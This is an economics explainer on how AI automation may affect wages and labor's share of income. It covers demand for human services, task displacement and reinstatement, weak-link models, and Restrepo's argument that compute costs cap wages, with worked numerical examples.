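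Inventing new goods changes the result. Suppose the machines make several kinds of goods, each with its own maximum benefit of 10, and people divide their consumption evenly among them. The table shows the share of spending that goes to human services, depending on how quickly new kinds of goods appear.

| Machine output per person | No new kinds | Number of kinds doubles when output quadruples | Number of kinds grows as fast as output |
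|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% | 9% |
| 4 | 33% | 6% | 2% |
| 16 | nearly 100% | 11% | 0.6% |
| 64 | nearly 100% | 63% | 0.2% |

The share of spending that goes to human services depends on how far the prices of machine-made goods fall as their output grows. If doubling output cuts their price relative to human services by more than half, the human share rises, and if the price falls by less than half, the human share shrinks. New kinds of goods keep prices up because people aren't yet tired of them. If machines make their goods without any human labor, the human share in the table is also the labor share.

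The middle column shows the risk of reading too much into history. The human share falls at first, because new goods appear fast enough to keep people interested, and rises later, once output has outpaced the invention of new goods. Centuries of low spending on singers are compatible with both this path and a permanent decline, so the early rows can't show which column describes the economy.

AI would speed up both the production of existing goods and the invention of new ones. Trammell expects invention to keep pace with production for a very long time. People will invent new human services too, but he thinks these are limited by what a human body and mind can do, while the range of things that advanced machines could make is practically unlimited. He forecasts that the taste for human services will slow the fall of the labor share without reversing it.

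He gives two further reasons. First, human services take up the customer's time, so someone who spends an evening at a play can't spend it on what machines offer. Second, people already spend more in total on films than on live theater, and many prefer a driverless taxi to one with a driver. If machine-made entertainment becomes good enough, some human services might have no customers even if they were free. This argument is persuasive for entertainment but weaker for services such as medicine or teaching, where a session with a machine can take as long as one with a person and the customer's choice depends on which is better.

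Land, natural beaches, raw materials and patented products will also be scarce, and could absorb income that might otherwise go to workers. Spending on contests such as lawsuits, marketing and war, where each side wants more because the other side has more, could do the same. Imas agrees that land, energy and computing capacity may take a large share of income, and he doesn't expect labor to be the main scarce resource.

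### Savers who never have enough

The table assumes that everyone has the same income and tastes. If people differ, a minority could determine the outcome. People who tire of consumption slowly have more reason to save, and savers end up with most of the wealth. Trammell argues that the economy's capital share would eventually be close to the capital share of whatever these savers buy.

Suppose two groups each own half of an economy's capital, which earns 10 percent a year. The spenders spend all their income, half of it on human services. The savers reinvest 80 percent of theirs and spend 2 percent on human services. At first, human services receive 26 percent of the owners' combined income. After 30 years, the savers own 91 percent of the capital and human services receive about 6 percent of the combined income, even though neither group's tastes have changed.

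In the past, investment also paid workers, because people built the factories and railways. If robots can build robots and data centers, reinvested income will employ hardly anyone. This weakens the evidence from household surveys, which show what rich people spend their money on but not how much they reinvest. Patel makes the same point using the example of Mark Zuckerberg, who pays for martial arts instructors but keeps most of his wealth in Meta stock, where it finances data centers.

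Some people may never feel they have enough capital. They might want it for political influence, a longer life or space exploration. A philanthropist who wants to create as many happy beings as possible could always use more money. Competition for status doesn't necessarily help workers either, since a billionaire can try to own the largest company instead of employing the largest household staff.

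Imas objects that most people don't value wealth for its own sake. In the discussion with Patel, he said that if people grow tired of what capital produces, the return on investment will fall and the rich will consume more. Past industrialists also gave away fortunes, and their heirs wasted others. Trammell replied that death and careless heirs kept determined savers from taking over the economy, and that much longer lives could remove this check. Imas did not answer the case in which wealth is so concentrated that a few unusual people are enough.

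The arithmetic of the savings argument is sound, but the argument requires high returns for decades and owners who can keep to their plans despite taxes, divorce and bad investments. The 10 percent return in my example would be harder to sustain if capital became so plentiful that its products lost their value. More immediately, a given gain in income from AI supports more human services if it goes to people who will spend it on them.

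### What evidence would decide it

Existing job data can show which work involves people, but not whether customers would pay to keep it that way. In *The Skill Content of AI*, Wong (2026) scored 746 American occupations on how much caring, teaching, persuading and similar contact they involve. Occupations with more of this contact tended to be more exposed to AI, with correlations of 0.40 to 0.54 depending on the measure of exposure. Nurses and elementary school teachers scored high on both contact and exposure. Their contact with people therefore doesn't prevent their other tasks from being exposed to AI, and the score doesn't measure whether patients and parents would refuse a machine that did the whole job.

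Imas proposes surveying customers with conjoint analysis, which infers how much people value each feature of a product from their choices among different versions. Researchers would describe a service done entirely by machines and the same service with a person doing one task, then see how much more people would pay for the second. If an AI medical consultation costs $10 and having a doctor deliver the diagnosis raises the price to $90, the doctor keeps only the patients who value having a human do it at $80 or more. Surveying the main services this way would replace the guess of 50 million jobs with an estimate.

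A study of demand for human services should compare people with different incomes. A doctor's time becomes more expensive as wages rise, so the same share of patients will keep choosing a doctor over a machine only if their willingness to pay rises at least as fast. The machine service in the comparison has to be as good as the human one, or researchers will mistake distrust of today's AI for a lasting preference for people.

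The hardest problem, which Patel raised, is that people can't say what they would pay for products that don't exist yet. Researchers could get around part of it by repeating the survey as new AI products appear. If families are still willing to pay the same premium for a human tutor after several generations of better AI tutors and other new products, Imas's case becomes stronger. If the premium shrinks each time a new product comes out, Trammell is probably right.

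## How automation removes tasks from workers and new tasks restore them

If a family insists on a human tutor, a person will keep doing that work however good machines become. Most tasks lack this protection. Someone who orders a contract review or a sales forecast usually cares only about the result, so the employer will choose whatever produces it most cheaply. In this part of the economy, demand for workers depends on how many of their tasks machines take over and how many new tasks appear that people can still do more cheaply. *Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019) provides the standard way to account for both.

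In the model that Korinek and colleagues build on, output comes from many tasks, and each task goes to whichever is cheaper, labor or capital. Suppose a lawyer costs $100 an hour and reviews four contracts in that time, so each review costs $25. If an AI system can do an equally good review with $20 of computing, the task moves to capital. It moves back to the lawyer if the cost of computing rises above $25 per review or the lawyer's pay falls below $80 an hour, even though the AI can still do it.

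Automation has two opposing effects on demand for labor. It lowers demand by displacing workers from the tasks it takes over, but it also reduces costs and makes the economy more productive, which raises demand for labor in the tasks that people still do. The creation of new tasks for workers, called reinstatement, is a separate effect. Acemoglu and Restrepo find that reinstatement always raises the labor share.

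### A worked example

Suppose an economy has an income of $100, of which $60 goes to workers. Machines take over 10 percent of the workers' tasks, for which they were paid $6, and do those tasks for 20 percent less. The economy saves $1.20, so the productivity of labor and capital combined rises by about 1.2 percent.

If buyers keep spending the same share of their budgets on each task, the 6 percent of income that paid for these tasks goes to the owners of machines, and the labor share falls from 60 to 54 percent. If one new task appears for every two that workers lose, the share falls only to 57 percent. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 across tasks, both labor shares are about half a percentage point higher, because the automated tasks become cheaper and take up less of the budget.

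Automation moves the same amount of income from workers to capital whether machines save 20 percent or almost nothing. If a supermarket replaces a cashier who costs $20 an hour with a checkout machine that costs $19, workers lose $20 an hour in pay and the economy gains $1. Acemoglu and Restrepo use the term "so-so automation" for automation that displaces many workers but saves little. An AI system that is barely cheaper than an office worker could be worse for workers as a group than one that costs a tenth as much.

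### Why the average wage can rise while labor's share falls

Caselli and Manning (2019) explain in *Robot Arithmetic* why workers who lose a tenth of their tasks need not earn less on average. Cheaper production leaves more output for workers and owners of capital to share. If savers will supply as much capital as firms want at an unchanged rate of return, competition among owners stops them from charging more for each machine. Additional machines then earn only what they add to output, and the rest of the gain goes to labor because the supply of workers is limited.

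In the example, the average wage then rises by about 2.5 percent. Output per worker rises by about 14 percent, much more than productivity does, because firms install about 31 percent more capital. The labor share still falls to 54 percent.

Without that extra capital, firms compete for a limited number of machines, and the machines' owners charge more. This increase can exceed the entire saving from automation. The table applies Korinek and colleagues' equations to the example, with an elasticity of substitution of 1 across tasks. The "moderate supply" column uses their assumption that the capital stock grows by 3 percent for every 1 percent increase in the price of using it.

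| Saving on each automated task | New tasks | Average wage, constant return on capital | Average wage, moderate supply of capital | Average wage, no extra capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | None | +2.5% | −2.2% | −8.5% |
| 20% | One for every two lost | +2.4% | 0.0% | −3.9% |
| 50% | None | +8.0% | +2.1% | −6.9% |

When the return on capital is constant, new tasks raise labor's share but make almost no difference to the average wage. They affect it more when capital is scarce, because firms don't need machines for the tasks that people do. With a moderate supply of capital, automation that saves 20 percent lowers the average wage, while automation that saves 50 percent raises it. In the worst case in the table, capital becomes so expensive that firms give about a tenth of the automated tasks back to people.

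Whether AI raises average pay may depend as much on how quickly companies can build data centers as on how many tasks AI learns. Korinek and colleagues assume that the supply of capital responds fairly strongly to higher returns, because investors around the world can finance computing capacity and builders can complete it in a year or two. In their extreme scenario for 2030, the average wage is 30 percent higher than it would be without AI if the return on capital stays constant, but 9 percent lower if capital responds only a third as strongly as they assume. The Bank of England's *The Labour Market Impact* notes, in slides on Caselli and Manning's work, that too little investment rather than too much hurts workers in that situation.

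The longer working-paper version, Caselli and Manning (2017), gives other exceptions. If robots need a rare earth metal, the owners of the metal could capture the gains. Companies might also gain market power and raise their profit margins, or machinery might become more expensive relative to consumer goods. The theorem concerns the average wage, which can rise while most workers lose. Caselli and Manning show that at least one type of worker must gain, and that all types gain if people can move freely enough between occupations to keep the pay gaps between them constant. But they compare economies that have finished adjusting, so their result doesn't show how a displaced accountant would fare over the next ten years. It also doesn't cover machines that can do everything people can, because labor would no longer be in limited supply.

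### The record since 1947

In the United States, new tasks roughly kept pace with automated ones from 1947 to 1987 but ran at about half their number from 1987 to 2017, according to Korinek and colleagues' summary of estimates by Acemoglu and Restrepo. The second period matches the case in the example where labor's share falls to 57 percent. Acemoglu and Restrepo attribute the slower employment growth of the later decades to faster displacement (especially in manufacturing), weaker reinstatement and slower productivity growth.

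Acemoglu and Restrepo inferred these tasks from industry data rather than counting them, using changes in labor's share of an industry's income that wages and the cost of capital don't explain. An industry where employers gained power over pay could therefore look like one that had automated. The finding that reinstatement weakened is useful evidence that it isn't guaranteed, but the ratio of one new task to two lost is a rough estimate.

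Economists also disagree about how far the American labor share has fallen. Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, cite a decline of more than nine points, from 67.8 percent in 1987 to 58.4 percent in 2019. Korinek and colleagues put the decline in the four decades after 1980 at slightly more than four points. Much of the difference comes from the choice of data and dates. In the longer series that Autor and Kausik use for their own calculations, the share fell by about 0.1 percent a year from 1954 to 2019, or roughly four points.

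If automation caused the whole decline, then by the example's arithmetic, workers lost about 7 percent of their tasks, net of new ones, using the smaller figure and 14 percent using the larger. The loss could be smaller, because economists also attribute the decline to globalization, weaker unions, changes in market structure and an aging population.

Autor and Kausik estimate that a 1 percent fall in the American labor share raises the average wage by about 2.4 percent, and that the falling share accounts for about 16 percent of real wage growth between 1954 and 2019. They assume competitive markets, and accept that wages would fall if companies were using market power to take a larger share. Their formula also has no term for how much each automated task saves, so it can't distinguish so-so automation from the more productive kind. The estimate is better evidence that labor's share and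 wages can move in opposite directions than that AI will raise pay.

### Expert and inexpert tasks

Counting tasks doesn't show which ones a worker loses. In *Expertise* (2025), Autor and Thompson use 303 American occupations to test the idea behind their contrast between bookkeepers and warehouse workers. They assume that each worker must be able to do every task that remains in the job, so automation changes who qualifies for it.

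Autor and Thompson measured expertise from the words in official task descriptions. They rated a task as more expert if its description used words that are rare in ordinary writing and typical of a particular field. They compared the tasks listed for each occupation in 1977 and 2018. Between 1980 and 2018, the number of accounting clerks fell from 1.62 million to 1.11 million, while their average hourly pay, adjusted for inflation, rose from $13.07 to $18.17. The number of stock and inventory clerks rose from 0.54 million to 1.48 million, and their pay fell from $14.30 to $12.43.

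The same pattern held across occupations. The number of tasks had a separate effect, since occupations that gained tasks tended to grow and those that lost tasks tended to shrink. Autor and Thompson acknowledge that the number of accounting clerks could also have fallen because each clerk became more productive and firms needed only so much bookkeeping. The data fit their theory well but don't show that a shortage of qualified people reduced employment.

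AI can change the expertise a job requires without taking over any of the job's tasks. A nurse with a good AI diagnostic tool may be able to do work that used to require a doctor. Althoff and Reichardt (2026), in *Task-Specific Technical Change and Comparative Advantage*, call this simplification and include it in a model of how workers choose occupations and learn skills. In their moderate scenario for AI progress, average wages rise by 28 percent, and the ratio of 90th-percentile to 10th-percentile wages falls by 24 percent. Occupations that gain the most jobs often lose the most in relative pay, as happens with inventory clerks.

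These gains depend on who uses AI. Althoff and Reichardt estimate that the costs of adopting it are highest for less skilled workers. When they include these costs, the average wage gain shrinks from 28 to 0.3 percent, though inequality still falls, by 15 percent. Simplification also gives people less reason to learn difficult skills, so average skill levels decline.

In *Beyond Job Displacement*, Autor and Thompson (2026) argue that AI can raise the barriers to elite occupations while opening others to more people. If AI drafts routine contracts, a senior lawyer's judgment may become more valuable. But if AI also supplies the judgment, anyone who can talk to a client may be able to do the job, for lower pay. Both cases depend on people still doing part of the job.

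### What happens if AI learns the new tasks too

Reinstatement worked in the past because machines couldn't do most new tasks when those tasks first appeared. A firm that bought computers needed programmers, and no machine could program. People learned the work and kept it for decades. A new task helps workers only while they can do it more cheaply than a machine, and AI could make that period much shorter.

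The amount of work that new tasks restore to people depends partly on how long people keep those tasks before machines take them over. Suppose new tasks equal to 1 percent of all work appear every year. If people keep each one for 30 years, then in the long run 30 percent of all work consists of new tasks that people still do. If they keep each one for three years, the share is 3 percent, and if they keep it for six months, the share is 0.5 percent. To keep the share at 30 percent when machines take over each task after three years, the economy would have to create new tasks ten times as fast, and the people doing them would have to change tasks every three years.

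Workers also need time to learn new tasks. Someone who trains for two years to do a task that AI learns in one will never be paid for it. The higher wages for new work are vulnerable for the same reason. *What makes new work different from more work?*, the MIT Stone Center's summary of research by Autor and three coauthors, attributes these higher wages to the scarcity of the expertise that new work requires. If an AI system acquires that expertise, its developer can run thousands of copies, and the scarcity disappears before many people have benefited from it.

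People may keep some new tasks for longer. A new task gives AI few past examples to learn from, and it may require judgment, which is still a weakness of current models. Some new tasks will be physical, and some customers will want a person. Even where AI can do a task, it may cost more than a worker, especially while computing capacity is scarce. The lack of examples will matter less as AI gets better at learning from a few, and people will keep their advantage in physical tasks only until robots can do them as well.

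Korinek and colleagues consider three scenarios rather than predict the outcome. They assume one new human task for every two automated in the mildest scenario, one for every four in the middle one, and none in the extreme one. History supports the first assumption, but only for machines that could not learn new work by themselves.

A better guide would be how long people keep the tasks that AI itself has created, such as supervising a group of AI agents. Reinstatement is working much as it did before if companies still employ many human supervisors after several generations of better agents. But if companies hand the supervision to other agents within a year or two, new tasks will keep appearing without creating much work for people.

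## Why the last unautomated tasks matter so much

Even if AI learns every new task within months, people will still have whatever old tasks machines can't yet do. These tasks may be few, but they could pay very well. An airline that automates booking, maintenance planning and baggage handling still can't operate more flights than its pilots can fly. Economists call a task like this a weak link. Production requires it, and more of everything else doesn't make up for a shortage of it.

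### When machines do most tasks for free

Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019), treat AI as the latest stage of automation, a process at least 200 years old. They ask how growth and income shares change as machines take over more tasks. The answer is clearest in an extreme case where tasks are gross complements, machines do some of them at no cost and in unlimited amounts, and people do the rest.

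Suppose every task matters equally and people are equally good at all of them. If σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks and q is the amount done of each task, then

output = [average over all tasks of q^(−(1 − σ) ÷ σ)]^(−σ ÷ (1 − σ))

When σ is below 1, the exponent on q is negative, so a task that machines do in unlimited amounts adds nothing to the average. Only the human tasks still limit output. If machines do a share β of the tasks and L people spread themselves evenly over the others, each human task gets L ÷ (1 − β) people. Substituting this into the equation gives

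output = L × (1 − β)^(−1 ÷ (1 − σ))

With σ at 0.5, output per worker is 4 times its starting level when machines do half the tasks, 100 times when they do 90 percent, and 10,000 times when they do 99 percent. At 90 percent, one tenfold gain comes from unlimited output of the automated tasks, and another comes from moving workers into the remaining tenth of the tasks, which yields the full tenfold only if every worker moves.

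If machines are free to use, their owners earn nothing from them, so all income goes to labor, whether machines do half the tasks or 99 percent of them. But if machines do every task, human work no longer limits output, and the formula behind this result breaks down because it divides by zero. Employers then don't need to hire anyone, and what people can earn depends on what it costs to use a machine instead. Almost complete automation and complete automation therefore have opposite implications for labor's share.

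The capital share, the part of income that goes to the owners of machines, rises when machines take over more tasks and falls when they get better at tasks they already do. It falls in the second case because the price of those tasks drops faster than their use grows. The economists Benjamin Jones and X. Liu showed in 2024 that these two effects can balance, so automation can continue for a long time without changing labor's share.

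### Jobs whose tasks must all go well

The same reasoning applies within a single job. In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer published a model of production in which one badly done task can ruin the whole product. He named it after O-rings, the rubber seals whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb apply this idea to automation. In their model, a job's output depends on the quality of its tasks multiplied together. A worker who hands one task to a machine has more time to do the others well.

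Suppose a consultant's report requires four tasks and she spends 10 hours on each. The value of the report is the product of four quality scores, and each score grows with the square root of the time she spends. If a machine takes over one task at the same quality, she can spend 13.3 hours on each of the others, and the report is worth 54 percent more. If the machine does three of the tasks, the report is worth twice as much as it was originally, but if it does all four, her employer no longer needs her.

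A machine that did one task half as well as she did would reduce the report's value by 23 percent, even if she spent the time saved on the other three. Her employer might therefore keep her on that task even if the machine were free.

Jones uses this logic to explain why radiologists are more numerous and better paid today than in 2016, when the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said hospitals should stop training them. Reading scans is only part of their work, and Jones argues that automating 75 percent of a job's tasks can raise pay. But he expects Uber drivers' pay to fall, because they have little left to do once the car drives itself.

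Gans and Goldfarb conclude that measures of AI exposure, which add up the tasks in a job that machines could do, overstate displacement when the tasks depend on one another. That seems right for the jobs they describe, but better work doesn't guarantee more jobs. If clients want only a fixed amount of consulting, a firm that saves time with AI can employ fewer consultants.

### What unlimited software would be worth

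Weak links also limit how much the economy gains from automating one kind of work. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) consider tasks that make up a share s of GDP. If machines start to do these tasks in unlimited amounts and nothing else changes, then

GDP after ÷ GDP before = (1 ÷ (1 − s))^(σ ÷ (1 − σ))

Software is about 2 percent of American GDP. With σ at 0.5, unlimited software would raise GDP by only about 2 percent. Replacing all cognitive labor would raise it more. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) reports a calculation from Jones's published article, in which cognitive labor is half of the economy's inputs and replacing all of it raises GDP by 19 percent. That matches the formula with σ at 0.2. The table shows how much the results depend on σ.

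| Elasticity between tasks (σ) | GDP gain from unlimited software | GDP gain from unlimited cognitive work | Output per worker when machines do 90% of tasks for free |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5% | 19% | 18 times |
| 0.5 | 2% | 100% | 100 times |
| 0.75 | 6% | 700% | 10,000 times |

The GDP formula holds the output of all other tasks fixed, so it leaves out the movement of displaced workers into other work, which is what matters most to them. Suppose cognitive workers, other workers and machines each receive a third of income, σ is 0.3, and AI makes cognitive work free. If the displaced workers find no other work, output rises by 19 percent, the other workers earn 78 percent more, and the displaced workers earn nothing.

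If the displaced workers all move into the other workers' tasks and do them equally well, output rises by 48 percent. But average pay falls to about 63 percent below its pre-AI level, because twice as many people now do these tasks with the same number of machines. The shortage of machines now limits output, and their owners collect most of the income. If the number of machines doubles too, output reaches 2.4 times its original level and average pay rises by 78 percent. With the number of machines fixed, pay would fall less if people could take over some of the machines' work. Still, a scarce human task raises pay only if the equipment it requires is plentiful, and only until too many people take up the task.

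### What computers earn

Jones and Tonetti find evidence for a low elasticity by looking at the income that computers generate. Computer chips now have about 50 million times as many transistors as they did in the 1970s, but information technology's share of income in American private business rose only from around 3.7 to 4.3 percent during the dot-com boom of the late 1990s. It has since fallen to about 3 percent, because computing became cheaper faster than companies found new uses for it.

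*Summer 2026 Journal of Economic Perspectives Freely Available Online* (Taylor, 2026) reprints the abstract of Jones's article, which explains that computers can invert matrices very quickly but people must still decide which matrix to invert. This describes older computers well but is a less reliable guide to AI agents, which make some of those decisions themselves. If AI took over tasks from people faster than it became cheaper, the owners of computing capacity would receive a rising share of income. A sustained increase in that share from 3 percent would therefore be an early sign that AI differs from earlier computers.

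### How much past growth depended on automation

Jones and Tonetti also estimate how much of past growth came from giving machines more tasks. They use official data on output, labor and capital for American private business from 1950 to 2023, for farming from 1950 to 2021, and for four industries, including computers and retail, from 1987 to 2017. In private business, the productivity of labor and capital combined grew 1.2 percent a year.

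They split this growth into a part that acts like having more workers and a part that acts like having more machines. The first grew by 2.3 percent a year, while the second shrank by 1 percent a year. Machines became less productive because automation spreads the existing machines over more tasks, which leaves fewer for each task, and concentrates workers on fewer tasks.

To separate this effect from improvements in the machines themselves, Jones and Tonetti needed to know how quickly machines had taken over tasks. No official statistics track this, so they asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list at least 100 essential tasks in each sector and estimate, decade by decade, how far machines had taken over each one. By these estimates, machines did 33 percent of the tasks in private business in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023, taking over about 1.7 percent of the remaining human tasks each year.

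The calculation also requires Jones and Tonetti to assume that newly automated tasks use at least as much labor, on average, as the tasks people keep. They base this on Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks hard for people tend to be easy for machines, and vice versa. Solving complicated equations takes a person a long time, so it is expensive and machines take it over early. Walking across a cluttered room takes a person little effort but is hard for a robot. The assumption is reasonable, but Jones and Tonetti leave testing it to later work.

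With σ at 0.3, the data imply that machines improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people improved at theirs. People may hardly have improved at all. Jones and Tonetti doubt that today's college graduates could invert a matrix without a computer much better than graduates could in 1950.

If a firm automates a task as soon as the machine becomes as cheap as the worker, it gains little at first. The gain comes later, because the machine keeps improving. A checkout machine that saves a supermarket a dollar an hour may therefore be so-so automation this year but become much more valuable over the next ten years.

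Jones and Tonetti then imagine that machines had kept improving after 1950 but had never taken over another task. In the March 2026 version of their paper, this assumption eliminates at least 87 percent of the productivity growth in private business between 1950 and 2023. The tasks machines already did would have become so cheap that they accounted for almost none of the economy's income, and the other two-thirds of tasks, still done by people, would have limited output.

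The 87 percent figure depends heavily on the assumptions behind it. It falls to 57 percent with σ at 0.1 and rises to 134 percent with σ at 0.5, meaning productivity would have declined. If the true automation rate was half of ChatGPT's estimate, the machines' advantage shrinks from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1, and the calculation no longer shows that automation mattered much. Jones and Tonetti call the measurement "heroic" and plan to repeat it many times to see how much the answers vary. The broader conclusion that the economy could not have reached today's income with only the automated tasks of 1950 is easier to believe than any particular percentage.

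Their model has no reinstatement because its list of tasks never changes. Preparing the soil, for example, is the same task whether a farmer uses an ox or a satellite-guided tractor. Even though no new human tasks appear, people keep part of the economy's income because machine tasks become cheap.

### Simulations of the coming decades

To look ahead, Jones and Tonetti add research to the model. Output funds research, which improves machines, and better machines take over more tasks in both production and research. One set of simulations continues the pattern of American business as a whole. In the other, which Jones calls "Moore's Law everywhere", machines throughout the economy improve as quickly as they have in the computer industry.

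In the slower simulation that Jones presented in May 2026, which continues the past pattern, income per person is 4 percent higher in 2040 than it would be with steady growth of 2 percent a year, and 15 percent higher in 2060. In the faster simulation, growth reaches about 7 percent in 2030 and 13 percent in 2040, when income per person is 3.2 times what it would be on the 2 percent trend. These estimates have changed between versions. The slower simulation's gain for 2060 was 19 percent in the January slides of Jones and Tonetti and 13 percent in the March paper, and they published another revision in November.

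In their simulations, Jones and Tonetti consider three long-run possibilities for how income is divided between labor and capital. If machines eventually do every task, the capital share rises to 100 percent. If 3 percent of tasks always require people, the capital share eventually falls to zero, and growth slows to 0.5 percent a year, the assumed rate at which people get better at those tasks. If the share of tasks that require people keeps shrinking toward zero but never reaches it, the capital share settles at about 38 percent.

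In the slower simulation, growth is nearly the same in all three cases for the next 75 years. Economists could therefore track growth for decades without learning from it whether labor will eventually receive all of the economy's income or none. A steady labor share in 2040 would be good news for workers at the time, but they couldn't tell from it whether the last tasks were safe from automation.

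Forecasts of economic growth vary widely. *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (Moll and Imas, September 2026) calls growth above 10 percent extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and 4 to 5 percent more reasonable. *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (Bayesian Investor, 2026) predicts at least 30 percent by 2040. Much of the disagreement is about how soon machines will be able to do the last human tasks.

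### Can firms get around the human tasks?

All these results assume a fixed σ. Most estimates of the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor fall between 0.3 and 0.7. Jones and Tonetti treat these estimates as an upper limit for σ, because the estimates also reflect firms automating more tasks when wages rise. But the estimates come from a period when nearly every production process needed people, and AI may let firms redesign those processes.

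A very low σ is also implausible over long periods. Neely (2026), in *Automation gains are bounded. Automation failures are not*, reports a calculation by Jones and Tonetti in which tasks worth 1 percent of GDP become a tenth as productive and output immediately falls by 68 percent. That figure matches their equations with σ at 0.2. With σ at 0.5, the loss would be about 8 percent. Neely's example of such a failure is the breakdown of a Delta Air Lines system that calculates weight distribution in aircraft. It delayed more than 1,000 flights, but crews kept others flying with manual workarounds. Companies have many more alternatives after a few years than on the day something breaks, so a σ that fits a sudden failure is probably too low for a forecast to 2060.

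Firms can also drop a human task without automating it. An insurer that sends inspectors to damaged homes, for example, could instead settle small claims from photographs and tolerate a little more fraud. The inspectors would lose their work even though no machine could inspect a house. In the limiting case above, the last human tasks receive all of the economy's income, so firms would gain enormously by avoiding them. This option limits what people can charge for a task to what it would cost to do without it.

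Coey makes a similar point about research in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026). In Jones and Tonetti's model, new ideas improve machines across all tasks, but companies would aim their research at the tasks that hold them back. Coey adds that the model doesn't distinguish progress in AI from other ideas, so it can't represent AI that speeds up its own development. AI might also make scientists more productive than the historical data suggest.

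These are good reasons to expect the last tasks to be automated faster than in the slower simulation. But a large reward doesn't guarantee a quick solution. Jones points out that self-driving cars are still spreading more than 20 years after the American defense agency DARPA held a race for driverless vehicles in 2005, even though companies had a strong incentive to automate driving.

Another of Coey's objections is more favorable to workers. Jones and Tonetti assume that either a machine or a person does each task, but people often use AI to do their own tasks better. If AI doubled what people could accomplish in the remaining human tasks, the limiting formula implies that output and pay would double, even if machines took over no more tasks.

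Bayesian Investor raises a deeper problem for workers: human work may stop being the weak link that limits output. Jones and Tonetti list tasks that people will probably do for decades, such as helping a patient with dementia through a confused night, rewiring a renovated building or running a kindergarten class. Bayesian Investor expects AI to do better than people by about 2030 at whichever of these tasks economic growth requires. That forecast depends on robots improving as quickly as software has, and there is little evidence that they will. But whenever it happens, if energy or land limits output instead of human work, a low elasticity of substitution won't help workers.

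As Trammell points out, no supply chain is fully automated yet, so a company's own payroll understates how much of its revenue pays for labor. Suppose a data center spends 10 percent of its revenue on its own staff, keeps 30 percent as profit and spends 60 percent on chips, electricity and construction. If half of what the suppliers receive pays for labor somewhere along the chain, workers get 40 percent of the data center's revenue, four times the share that goes to its own staff.

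If robots took over the suppliers' work, the workers' share would fall to the 10 percent that the data center pays its own staff. If robots took over the staff's jobs too, workers would get nothing, and none of the historical data covers that case.

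## What sets wages if AI can do all the work

If machines can do every task, employers won't pay a worker more than it would cost to have a machine do the same work, however scarce such workers are. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) works out what this limit implies for wages and for labor's share of income.

### A limit on pay

Restrepo defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can do every kind of valuable work with a finite amount of compute, the computing capacity that runs AI systems. For physical work, compute includes the energy and machinery the AI uses. Compute is limited at any moment, so people may keep some work because the compute needed to automate it is worth more elsewhere. But he assumes the supply of compute grows without end.

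He then divides work into two kinds. The economy can't keep growing without more "bottleneck" work, such as producing energy, feeding people and doing science. These tasks resemble the weak links of the last section. Other work is "supplementary": the economy can keep growing with a fixed amount of it, without the price of that work rising out of control. His examples include crafts, hospitality, design and customer support, though he accepts that the boundary between the two kinds will depend on what people want in the future.

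AI eventually does every kind of bottleneck work, alone or alongside people. Suppose AI did all the science and people did all the farming. As compute grew, research would expand while the food supply stayed the same, and food would become so expensive that owners of compute would move some of their compute into farming. The price of supplementary work never rises enough to attract compute, so people may keep doing it.

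For a worker who competes with AI, pay settles at

wage = price of a unit of compute × units of compute needed to replace the worker

Suppose an AI system needs 100 units of compute to do an accountant's hour of work, and each unit could produce 30 cents' worth of something else. Hiring the accountant frees compute worth $30, so competition between employers brings her pay to $30 an hour but no higher. People in supplementary work that hasn't been automated earn less than it would cost to replace them, because otherwise employers would use AI instead.

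Doubling the supply of compute doesn't change the accountant's wage, because the economy can expand every kind of bottleneck work together and another unit of compute is still worth 30 cents. If better algorithms halve the compute needed for every kind of work, each unit becomes worth twice as much, and she still earns $30. But if the algorithms halve the compute needed only for accounting, her pay falls to about $15, unless she can do other work that takes more compute to replace.

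Since pay doesn't grow with compute, labor's share of income shrinks. Suppose workers and owners of compute each start with $50 of income. Compute then grows 32-fold, while wages and the price of compute stay the same. Workers still receive $50, but the owners receive $1,600. Labor's share has fallen from 50 percent to about 3 percent, although no one is poorer. Total income is 16.5 times as high, and a worker who owns no compute gets none of the increase.

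Labor's share wouldn't necessarily collapse as soon as AGI arrived. Restrepo puts the capacity of the world's computers at about 10^21 operations a second and that of a human brain at 10^15 to 10^18. On those figures, eight billion brains have between 8,000 and 8 million times the capacity of all computers, and compute would have to double 13 to 23 times to catch up. But the real gap may be much smaller, because an AI system doesn't have to imitate a brain to do a person's job. He cites a long-run estimate of 10^54 operations a second for compute, which would make the human share negligible.

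### Would workers earn more than before AGI?

Restrepo also argues that workers as a group end up with higher pay than before AGI. If 1 percent of workers moved to a zone without AGI and produced things the old way, they would earn their old wages. If those wages were higher than what the same workers add to the AGI economy, their move would raise total output. In a competitive economy, rearranging production alone cannot raise total output, so workers must already be earning at least their old wages.

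The argument needs four assumptions. Competition must make employers pay people what they add to output. Production must have constant returns to scale, so that 1 percent of the workforce can produce 1 percent of the old output. Labor and compute must be the only scarce inputs, so that people in the zone don't need land or minerals that the AGI economy also uses. And "before AGI" must mean an economy with no compute.

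The last assumption makes the result much less reassuring. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, point out that work is already partly automated, so workers could be better off than in a world without compute and still worse off than today. They also question the assumption of constant returns, because rare earth minerals could limit production and consumers change what they buy as they grow richer. If the owners of AI gain overwhelming political power, workers may not receive what they add to output.

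In their podcast episode *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, the economists Benzell and Fradkin discuss a problem with the zone itself, which is that a very capable AI might use up the wood and other materials before people could make anything from them. Benzell still thinks there is a 70 percent chance that the average real wage will be higher a century after AGI than now. Restrepo concedes that his argument does not hold for wages if other inputs are scarce, but replies that the combined income from labor, land and other inputs besides compute would still rise. That increase would help workers only if they owned some of the land.

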